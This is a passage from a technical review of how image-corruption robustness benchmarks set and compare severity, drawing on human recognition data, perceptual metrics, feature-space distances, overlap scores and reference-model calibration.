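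Their own test set has gaps too. It covers only 59% of the range for shot noise and 64% for impulse noise, because the amount of noise grows exponentially with the parameter, so equally spaced settings produce few mildly corrupted images. They argue that this has a limited effect, since the fitted curve starts from the known accuracy on clean images. That seems reasonable for the area as a whole, but the curve inside the gap is interpolated and does not reliably show how well a model tolerates slight shot noise.

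Shen and colleagues describe a remedy that fits a curve of Δv against the parameter, draws target values of Δv evenly, looks up the settings that produce them, and repeats until every bin has enough pictures. They consider it computationally demanding. It would take less computation to look at the first few thousand pictures and then draw more settings from the part of the range that produces the sparse bins. The added settings don't bias a bin's accuracy as long as they produce the same kind of picture at that Δv.

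### People as a test of the scale

Even with full coverage, the scale is common to all corruption types only if equal visual change has equal effects. Shen and colleagues collected the data to test this for recognition. On Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, 7,718 people saw one picture at a time for 200 milliseconds and chose which of 16 everyday categories it belonged to. A noise pattern followed each picture to limit further visual processing. Nobody saw the same photograph twice, even in a different version. The participants gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted pictures and 50,000 on originals.

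The study covers 14 corruption types: the nine in the table, uniform noise, simple blur, median blur and two kinds of colour change. For every type, human accuracy falls slowly at first, then quickly beyond a turning point. Under uniform noise, the turning point is a Δv of about 0.8.

If visual change equalized recognizability, all 14 curves would coincide. Shen and colleagues treated two curves as the same if their 83% confidence intervals overlapped, which is roughly a test for a difference at the 5% level. By this standard, the types fall into these groups:

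| Group | Types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse, uniform |
| Blur | simple, median, Gaussian, glass, defocus |
| No match with any other type | motion blur, brightness, frost, hue and saturation, colour jitter |

VIF therefore works as a common scale within the noise group and within the blur group. A benchmark builder can match glass blur to defocus blur by Δv and expect people to recognize about the same share of objects. The noise curves don't coincide with the blur curves, though, so the data don't support the same expectation when noise is matched to blur. The curves for the other five corruption types start to fall at different points and have different slopes.

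Agreement within groups is a fairly easy test, because Gaussian and uniform noise damage an image in nearly the same way and many metrics would probably match them well. Overlapping intervals also don't prove that two curves are equal. With a hypothetical standard error of 2 percentage points each, two curves could differ by about 5 points and still count as the same. That difference may be tolerable for a benchmark.

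Hu and colleagues' limits put figures on the disagreement across types. If visual change had the same effect everywhere, people would start to make more mistakes at about the same Δv for every type, but the limits vary widely:

| Corruption type | Limit for correctness | Limit for consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
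| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| RGB colour shift | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

People could still spot a car under defocus blur when only an estimated 2% of the visual information remained, as measured by VIF, but under colour jitter they began to make more mistakes with 52% left. The high limit for blur fits VIF's emphasis on fine detail, which matters little for deciding whether there is a car. The limit for colour jitter may be low because the software computes VIF in greyscale, in which case a change of hue can confuse people without raising Δv much.

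These limits are rough. Each one marks the point where a drop became statistically detectable, so it depends on both human vision and the number of answers in each interval. For brightness, the paper's table gives 0.87 but its text gives 0.80. The task was also easier than naming one of 1,000 classes. Still, imprecision of this size is unlikely to explain a spread from 0.48 to 0.98.

The limits also change with image size. For JPEG compression, the limit for correctness fell from 0.94 on full-size photographs to 0.60 on CIFAR-10's thumbnails, and for contrast it fell from 0.77 to 0.63. So people tolerated more visual change from JPEG compression than from contrast loss on full-size photographs, but slightly less on thumbnails. Anyone who builds a benchmark with a different image size has to test the scale again.

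### Using the human curves to correct the scale

Shen and colleagues released their human data openly, so a builder can also partly fix this problem by matching corruption types at equal human accuracy instead of equal Δv. Suppose, as an invented example, that people's accuracy falls to 70% at a Δv of 0.90 under noise and 0.96 under blur. The builder would then treat those two levels as matched, even though their Δv differs. VIF would still be used to measure each picture, and the builder would use human accuracy to convert between types.

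The conversion holds for people who glance at a picture and choose among 16 categories. With more time, they might recognize objects at higher values of Δv. Finer categories would probably also shift the matched levels.

The 14 types do not include fog, JPEG compression, snow, zoom blur, contrast, pixelation or elastic warping, so the human curves cover only eight of ImageNet-C's 15 main types, plus Gaussian blur from its extra set. Hu and colleagues' limits add some human data for JPEG compression and contrast. Neither study has human data for fog, so anyone building the benchmark would have to collect it.

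To save some of that work, Shen and colleagues suggest using the human curve for one corruption type for another if people can't tell the two apart. To check this, they show participants pictures, ask whether the same corruption damaged them, and test whether the answers are better than chance. They estimate this takes about 5 minutes of participants' time, compared with about 5.5 hours for a full recognition experiment.

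The shortcut is unreliable with too few answers. With 20 answers, a person must get 15 right to beat chance at the 5% level. Someone who can tell the types apart well enough to be right 65% of the time would fall short about three times in four, and the builder would wrongly conclude that the two types look the same. The method also misses types that look different but affect recognition equally, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge.

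Gaussian and uniform noise have the same effect on human accuracy, but most of the models did better relative to people under uniform noise. This difference appeared only above a Δv of 0.8. Since the human curves agree, the difference comes from the models. Researchers can draw this kind of conclusion from a benchmark once its levels are equally hard for people.

### Two scores relative to human performance

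Shen and colleagues also use the human curve as a yardstick for models. Their two indices compare the areas under the two curves:

HMRI = 1 − (area by which people lead ÷ area under the human curve)

MRSI = area by which the model leads ÷ area under the model's curve

HMRI, the human-relative model robustness index, is 1 if the model equals or beats people at every Δv. MRSI, the model robustness superiority index, is above 0 if the model beats people at some Δv. A model can have an HMRI below 1 and an MRSI above 0 if its curve crosses the human curve.

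For a standard ResNet-50, they give the area and both indices for three types. From these one can work back to the area under the human curve:

| Corruption type | Area, ResNet-50 | Area, people (derived) | HMRI | MRSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median blur | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.000 |
| Glass blur | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.003 |
| Frost | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.011 |

The areas under the human accuracy curves are similar, even though the frost curve differs from the others. People remain accurate over most of the scale, so a slightly earlier turning point reduces the area only a little. The mismatch between corruption types therefore affects the area less than it affects a comparison at a single high level. ResNet-50's area is 10 points lower for frost than for median blur, while the human area is only about 2 points lower, so most of ResNet-50's gap seems to come from a weakness of the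 network.

On Gaussian noise, none of the 21 models reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy. The three best models overtook people once Δv exceeded 0.85, where people's accuracy was already falling fast. The remaining gap between models and people was largest for blur.

The consistency scores need more caution. Three models reached an HMRI of 1 for consistency under Gaussian noise, and all of them were more consistent than people at low Δv. But no participant saw both the original and corrupted versions of a photograph, so the human scores compare answers from different people. Any disagreement between those people lowers the human scores even when the corruption is invisible, while a model always gives the same answer for an unchanged picture.

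Shen and colleagues then retrained ResNet-50 on about 12,000 training photographs with randomly chosen settings. Its area rose from 0.53 to 0.69 for median blur, from 0.47 to 0.65 for glass blur and from 0.43 to 0.58 for frost. They attribute the gains to the wider range of damage. A network retrained on ImageNet-C's five settings would have been a useful comparison, because training on frost of any kind might have produced part of the gain.

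### The published version and later work

Shen and colleagues published the study in 2025 at WACV, a computer vision conference. They used the same 14 corruption types and 7,718 participants. They chose VIF over learned metrics such as LPIPS because the kinds of damage VIF can handle are clear from its mathematical definition, while the scope of a learned metric may depend on its training pictures in unpredictable ways. They leave a comparison with other metrics to future work, so another metric might bring the human curves for noise, blur and frost closer together.

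*Decompovision* extends the human-based requirements to more complex vision tasks. It splits a task into subtasks, derives a requirement for each from human data, and combines the requirements. Tasks that have a subtask in common can then use the same human data for it.

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used generated pictures to test more than 40 classifiers on gradually increasing shifts. They found that the ranking of the classifiers could change with the size of the shift, and the continuous scale let them locate the point where a model fails. These are further reasons to report a curve, since a single area would show neither.

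*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for systems that count people in crowds, doesn't attempt a common scale. It states that its light, moderate and high levels rank severity only within one type of corruption, and don't equate perceptual strength or counting difficulty across types. Unlike a scale based on VIF, it does adapt some corruptions to the task. For example, the length of a motion blur depends on the median spacing between heads in each picture, so dense and sparse crowds get blurs that are similar relative to that spacing.

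*Do machines fail like humans?* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) bases its severity scale on the loss of human accuracy instead of VIF. This avoids the question of whether a given Δv means the same under blur as under frost, but every new corruption type needs its own experiment with people.

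## Using model features or model errors to select and scale corruptions

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, while a neural network can label millions of corrupted pictures in days. Some benchmark builders therefore compare corruptions by the changes they cause inside a network, or set severity by the number of errors a network makes. Both approaches are useful, but mostly for purposes other than judging whether two corruptions are equally severe for people.

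### Distance in a network's feature space

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) investigates why some training methods do so well on ImageNet-C. Many of these methods rely on data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images so that the network learns from more varied examples. If the alterations resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions, the good results may not carry over to other kinds of corruption.

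To test this, they needed a distance between two ways of altering pictures, or transforms. They represent a transform t by the average shift it causes in a network's last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which the network picks a class:

f(t) = average over pictures x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)]

where h(x) is the list for picture x. The network had trained with standard augmentation only, so it had no special experience with the transforms under study. The distance between two transforms is the straight-line distance between their shifts.

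An augmentation scheme produces many different transforms, so there is more than one way to measure how close it comes to a corruption. Mintun and colleagues use the minimal sample distance:

1. Draw 100 random versions of the corruption at one severity level and average their shifts over 100 pictures.
2. Draw 100,000 random transforms from the augmentation scheme and compute the shift of each.
3. Take the distance from the corruption's average shift to the closest of these.

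An invented example with two features shows why they use the closest transform rather than the average one. Suppose a corruption shifts the features by (3, 0).

| Scheme | Shifts of three sampled transforms | Distance from the average shift | Minimal sample distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | (3, 0.5), (−4, 2), (0, 6) | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| Narrow | (1, 0), (1.5, 0), (2, 0) | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The broad scheme is farther from the corruption on average, but one of its transforms almost reproduces it. A network may need only a few such examples. Mintun and colleagues confirmed this by training on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur. The error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise.

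They then took nine common transforms, such as rotations and colour changes, and trained a network with each of the 512 possible subsets. The rank correlation between minimal sample distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C. It reached 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur, but only 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.27 for brightness.

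These correlations compare training schemes on one corruption at a time. They don't show that two corruptions at the same feature distance from the clean pictures are equally severe, and they may not be, because the method averages the feature shifts across pictures before measuring the length, so opposite shifts cancel. If a corruption moves one picture's features by +1 and another's by −1, the average shift is zero although both pictures changed. LPIPS avoids this by computing a distance for each picture first. Cancellation may contribute to the weak result for brightness. Mintun and colleagues suspect that their features represent brightness poorly because it varies so much from picture to picture.

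### Choosing corruptions unlike ImageNet-C

Feature distance is more useful for choosing which corruptions to include. Mintun and colleagues used it to build ImageNet-C-bar, a benchmark of ten corruption types that differ as much as possible from those in ImageNet-C. They wrote 30 candidate corruptions, including warps, colour distortions and patterned noise, each at ten severities at which they thought people could still interpret the images.

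Picking the most distant candidates directly would have favoured the strongest damage, because heavier corruption tends to move the features farther. They therefore controlled for difficulty first:

1. Group each candidate's severities into sets of five whose spread in error resembles ImageNet-C's.
2. Combine sets from ten different candidates, and keep the combination only if a baseline network's average error is within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C.
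3. For each corruption in the combination, find the distance to the nearest ImageNet-C corruption. This step compares average shifts, since both sides are now corruptions.
4. Repeat for 100,000 combinations, rank the candidates by their average contribution to the distance, and keep the top ten.
5. Among the combinations made of these ten, choose the severities whose average error is closest to ImageNet-C's.

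The baseline ResNet-50 makes almost the same share of errors on both benchmarks. Every augmentation method they tested does worse on the new one:

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1% | 57.7% | −0.4 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | +0.7 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | +3.2 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | +3.4 |
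| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | +4.4 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | +5.1 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | +7.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | +7.3 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, lowers the baseline's error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on ImageNet-C-bar. The improvement from DeepAugment with AugMix shrinks by the same amount but is still 9.4 points on ImageNet-C-bar. AutoAugment's improvement shrinks the least, but it was also the smallest on ImageNet-C.

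Greater difficulty doesn't seem to explain the losses. Mintun and colleagues tested five networks that don't owe their robustness mainly to augmentation, and the networks' errors changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points. The feature distance is less certain. It placed "blue noise sample" far from ImageNet-C, although this corruption resembles impulse noise and most of the augmentation methods improved on it. Without that corruption and a checkerboard pattern, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would be nearly level with the baseline.

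ImageNet-C-bar matches severity only for the benchmark as a whole. The baseline error is 34% under Perlin noise, a cloudy random pattern, and 85% under concentric sine waves. The benchmark therefore supports comparisons between training methods, but it is still hard to tell whether a model is more robust to one corruption type than to another.

### Overlap between corruptions

A benchmark can also be lopsided because several of its corruptions test nearly the same weakness. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measure this by training on one corruption and testing on another. They train three copies of a network: one with corruption a in its training pictures, one with corruption b, and a standard one with neither. For each copy m, they compute

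R(m, a) = accuracy under corruption a ÷ accuracy on clean pictures

and likewise for b. The overlap is then

O = ½ · { [R(mₐ, b) − R(m₀, b)] ÷ [R(m_b, b) − R(m₀, b)] + [R(m_b, a) − R(m₀, a)] ÷ [R(mₐ, a) − R(m₀, a)] }

with negative results set to 0. Here mₐ and m_b are the copies trained on a and b, and m₀ is the standard copy. Each fraction compares the benefit of training on the other corruption with the benefit of training on the right one.

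Suppose, with invented figures, that training on blur raises R under blur from 0.5 to 0.9, while training on noise raises it only to 0.6. The first fraction is 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25. Suppose also that training on noise raises R under noise from 0.4 to 0.8, while training on blur raises it to 0.6. The second fraction is 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5. The overlap is the average of the two fractions, about 0.38.

Computing the overlap between all pairs of corruptions in ImageNet-C took 30 trained networks and two weeks on one graphics processor, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped substantially, and two different network designs gave very similar results. Laugros and colleagues then split ImageNet-C into a group of eight corruptions (the noises, blurs and pixelation) and a group of the other seven. Training with ANT, which adds learned noise, lowered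 the average corruption error by 21 points in the first group and 5 in the second. Three other methods also lowered it more in the first group, by 10 to 22 points compared with 5 to 10 in the second.

They attribute this to the imbalance in ImageNet-C, which researchers had used to judge their methods. Alternatively, damage to fine detail may be easier to counter by augmentation. Either way, a method that helps mainly against noise and blur gets a good average score.

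Overlap can also show which corruptions a benchmark misses. Two corruptions, a plain border over the edges of the picture and a plain square over part of it, had no overlap with any type in ImageNet-C. ANT raised the corruption error on both, from 53 to 58 for the border and from 63 to 71 for the square.

In a second paper, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), Laugros, Caplier and Ospici computed overlaps for 40 corruptions and grouped those with similar overlap patterns into six categories. Five correspond roughly to spatial changes, blur, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour, and the sixth is mixed. Across 21 networks, the average correlation between robustness to two corruptions was 0.67 when both were in the same category and 0.10 when they were not.

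They generated thousands of random benchmarks from these categories and compared them with five collections of naturally shifted pictures, such as sketches and objects in unusual positions. With 12 corruptions, two from each category, the average correlation between synthetic and natural robustness was 0.74, but it fell to 0.68 in the most unbalanced versions. Three corruptions from each category gave 0.75, compared with 0.70 or less for ImageNet-C and its companion ImageNet-P. However, both older benchmarks predicted results on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, better than the balanced ones did.

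Equal numbers from each category still don't guarantee equal influence on the average, because influence also depends on severity. In this invented example, a benchmark has one noise and one fog corruption:

| Loss of accuracy | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 40 points | 30 points |
| Mild fog | 5 points | 10 points |
| Thick fog | 15 points | 30 points |
| Average with mild fog | 22.5 points | 20 points |
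| Average with thick fog | 27.5 points | 30 points |

B does better in mild fog and A does better in thick fog. Overlap scores also require sensible severities from the start. If a corruption is so mild that training on it barely helps, the denominator of one fraction is close to zero and the score becomes unstable.

### Setting severity by a reference model's accuracy

The most direct way to make corruptions equally difficult for a network is to measure its accuracy and adjust the corruptions' settings. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) did this for a benchmark called Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), which tests systems that keep adapting to new, unlabelled images while in use. Some of these systems eventually become less accurate than the same model without adaptation, which the researchers call collapse.

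Earlier tests of this kind strung together the level 5 pictures of ImageNet-C, one corruption type after another. When accuracy dropped, it was hard to tell whether the system was failing or the next type was harder. CCC removes much of this ambiguity by blending from one type into the next at a roughly constant difficulty:

1. Interpolate the parameters of all 15 types to get severities from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25.
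2. Apply every ordered pair of types at every combination of severities to 5,000 ImageNet pictures, and record the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50.
3. Choose a target accuracy: 34% for the easy version, 17% for the medium one and 2% for the hard one.
4. For each pair, find a path that weakens the first type and strengthens the second in steps of 0.25, with an average accuracy as close as possible to the target.

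With 210 ordered pairs, 441 severity combinations per pair and 5,000 pictures per combination, the second step required about 463 million pictures. Most benchmarks don't need pairs, and calibrating 15 single corruption types at 20 settings each would take 1.5 million pictures, about 300 times fewer. At 17% accuracy, 5,000 pictures per setting give a standard error of about half a percentage point, which is precise enough for most purposes.

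Press and colleagues measured accuracy at every setting, so they could detect a higher level that is easier than a lower one. Interpolating between native levels and trusting their order would miss such cases. The published procedure matches the average along a path, however, so single steps can still be easier or harder than the target.

The better control affected the results. EATA, a self-adjusting method, raised the accuracy of a vision transformer (ViT) from 40.1% to 44.4% on the older test but lowered it from 42.0% to 38.5% on medium CCC. Some of the difference may come from the length of the tests, since each CCC run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the older test.

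The price is that the difficulty is constant only for the reference model. These are the accuracies of three networks that don't adjust themselves:

| Network | Medium CCC | Hard CCC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, the reference | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Swin transformer | 33.2% | 9.3% |
| ViT | 42.0% | 22.0% |

The hard version is easier for ViT, which gets 22.0% right, than the medium version is for ResNet-50, which gets 17.3% right. Press and colleagues found that ViT's accuracy also stays stable during a run, as their test of collapse requires. That stability doesn't show that any two corruption types are equally hard for ViT. They consider the AlexNet normalization of ImageNet-C outdated, but a ResNet-50 scale will become outdated too.

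Scaling corruptions by a model's errors is fully circular, whereas LPIPS only risks circularity. Matching the severity of noise and fog by ResNet-50's accuracy guarantees that ResNet-50 will seem to handle them equally well, and models that share its weaknesses will look better than they should.

Matching corruptions by model accuracy does not ensure that people can recognize the corrupted images equally well. Dodge and Karam's results suggest that this approach would make blur too strong relative to noise. However, the newer models that Shen and colleagues tested lagged furthest behind people on blur, so calibrating with those models could make blur too weak. The choice of reference model can therefore change which corruption is too severe for people.

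### Whether quality scores predict machine errors

If quality scores predicted network errors well, a benchmark builder could use them to make corruptions equally hard for networks without choosing a reference model. Results appear to conflict, mainly because some studies compare averages within one corruption type, while others compare single images or many types at once.

Temel and colleagues tested the easiest case in 2018 with CURE-OR, their collection of household object photographs. They averaged the accuracy of Amazon's and Microsoft's commercial recognition services on ten objects. For each corruption type, they divided the pictures into 90 groups, one for each combination of five cameras, three studio backdrops and six corruption levels, counting the clean pictures as one level. They compared each group's average accuracy with its average quality score. UNIQUE, the third metric in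 the table, is a learned measure of colour and structure.

| Corruption type | PSNR | SSIM | UNIQUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty lens, one pattern | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Contrast | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Underexposure | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Overexposure | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

PSNR had the highest rank correlation for most corruption types, although SSIM and UNIQUE usually agreed better with human quality ratings. Temel and colleagues never pooled the types, so their correlations don't show whether blur and overexposure at the same PSNR are equally hard for the two services. They also excluded the real living room and office, where accuracy was very different for reasons the quality scores couldn't capture.

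Quality scores predict model errors much less well for single pictures than for averages over many pictures, even within one corruption type. In *Towards an Image Utility Assessment Framework for Machine Perception*, Khan, Valenzise and colleagues compressed ImageNet pictures with JPEG and separated those that kept their original label from those that a network then got wrong. In a small sample, the PSNR and SSIM scores of the two groups overlapped heavily. Averaging over many pictures hides this overlap because it cancels differences in how easy each picture was to classify before corruption.

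Khan and colleagues then trained a small network to predict directly whether a compressed picture would still be useful to a classifier. It was right for 84% to 91% of test pictures, depending on the classifier, and for 93% when three classifiers had to agree on the label. These figures are somewhat higher than they would be if the researchers had included borderline cases. A picture counted as useful only if the classifier gave the correct class a probability above 0.9, and as useless only if it chose a wrong class and gave the correct one a probability below 0.1.

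In *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network*, Drenkow and Unberath (2025) argue that we shouldn't expect ordinary quality scores to predict network performance. In their causal diagram, the picture determines both its quality score and the network's answer, and no arrow connects the score to the answer. Once the picture is known, the score therefore adds no information about whether the answer is correct. They conclude that a metric can reliably predict performance only if it uses some of the same features as the network.

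The first part of this argument proves less than it seems to. The metric's score and the model's answer are both fixed for a given picture, so the same independence would hold even if the metric predicted every error perfectly. Across many pictures, a common cause usually creates a correlation, since heavy noise can lower both quality and accuracy. Experiments are needed to measure how strong that correlation is.

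Drenkow and Unberath compared average quality scores with the average accuracy of three classifiers across all 75 combinations of corruption type and severity level in ImageNet-C. The rank correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.43. For single images, the scores were little better than chance at separating correct from incorrect classifications. This test is harder than CURE-OR's because it mixes all corruption types.

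However, all four metrics tested in the paper are no-reference metrics, which score the corrupted image without comparing it to the original. The paper extends its conclusion to full-reference metrics by the same causal argument, without testing them. The low correlations are therefore not direct evidence against PSNR, SSIM, VIF or LPIPS.

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ML-CLIPSim*, provide a more relevant test. They paired damaged versions of the same picture whose PSNR differed by no more than about 0.5 dB. The damage included compression, blur, noise, resizing and colour changes. Several networks for classification, detection and segmentation then "voted" for the version that changed their output less. The table gives the share of pairs in which each metric agreed with the networks' preference:

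| Metric | Agreement |
|---|---|
| PSNR | 62% |
| MS-SSIM | 73% |
| DISTS | 77% |
| LPIPS | 80% |
| ML-CLIPSim | 83% |

The versions in each pair had nearly equal PSNR by design, so PSNR could do little to distinguish them. LPIPS did much better, but it picked the wrong version in one pair out of five. Ding and colleagues trained ML-CLIPSim on votes of this kind, so its lead is unsurprising. Like the consistency scores of Shen and colleagues, the votes measure whether the output stays the same, not whether it is correct.

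*Image Quality Assessment for Machines* (Wang, Zhang and Lin, 2025) reports stability and correctness separately for 75 networks and 2.5 million corrupted images. The researchers conclude that seven metrics designed for human vision do not adequately predict either. Even metrics trained on the networks' responses had trouble with subtle corruption and corruption of the background, and they predicted correctness less well than stability.

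Correlations can be much higher when the score comes from a classifier. Drenkow and Unberath used CLIP, which can compare a picture with the names of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and took its confidence in the best match as the quality score. Across the 75 combinations, the rank correlation with the other networks' accuracy was between 0.74 and 0.96, depending on how they computed the confidence. This makes CLIP useful for predicting accuracy on unlabelled pictures. As a severity scale, it has the same drawback as calibration with ResNet-50, because it measures how hard the pictures are for one network.

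### Matching the scale to the question

These methods do different jobs, and a builder may need more than one of them:

| Question | Suitable method | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does a training method help against unfamiliar damage? | Choose distant corruptions by feature distance, and fix the average difficulty with a baseline model | Whether the chosen types are equally severe |
| Does the benchmark test one weakness several times? | Overlap scores | How strong each corruption should be |
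| Does a self-adjusting system stay stable as the damage changes? | Accuracy of a fixed reference model | How hard the damage is for other models and for people |
| How accurate will a model be on unlabelled pictures? | Confidence of a separate classifier | Whether errors come from damage or from difficult content |
| Does a model handle fog worse than noise that people find equally hard? | Human recognition | Difficulty for machines |

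For the last question, a reference model can at most suggest settings to try first.

A builder who does want equal difficulty for machines can rely less on any one network by averaging the accuracy of several with different designs and training data, excluding the models under test. It also helps to publish each reference network's accuracy separately, because noise and fog can match on average even when one network is much less accurate on noise and another is much less accurate on fog. Benchmark users need to know about such differences. The report should also name the exact model weights, since retraining the same design with different augmentation can shift the whole scale.
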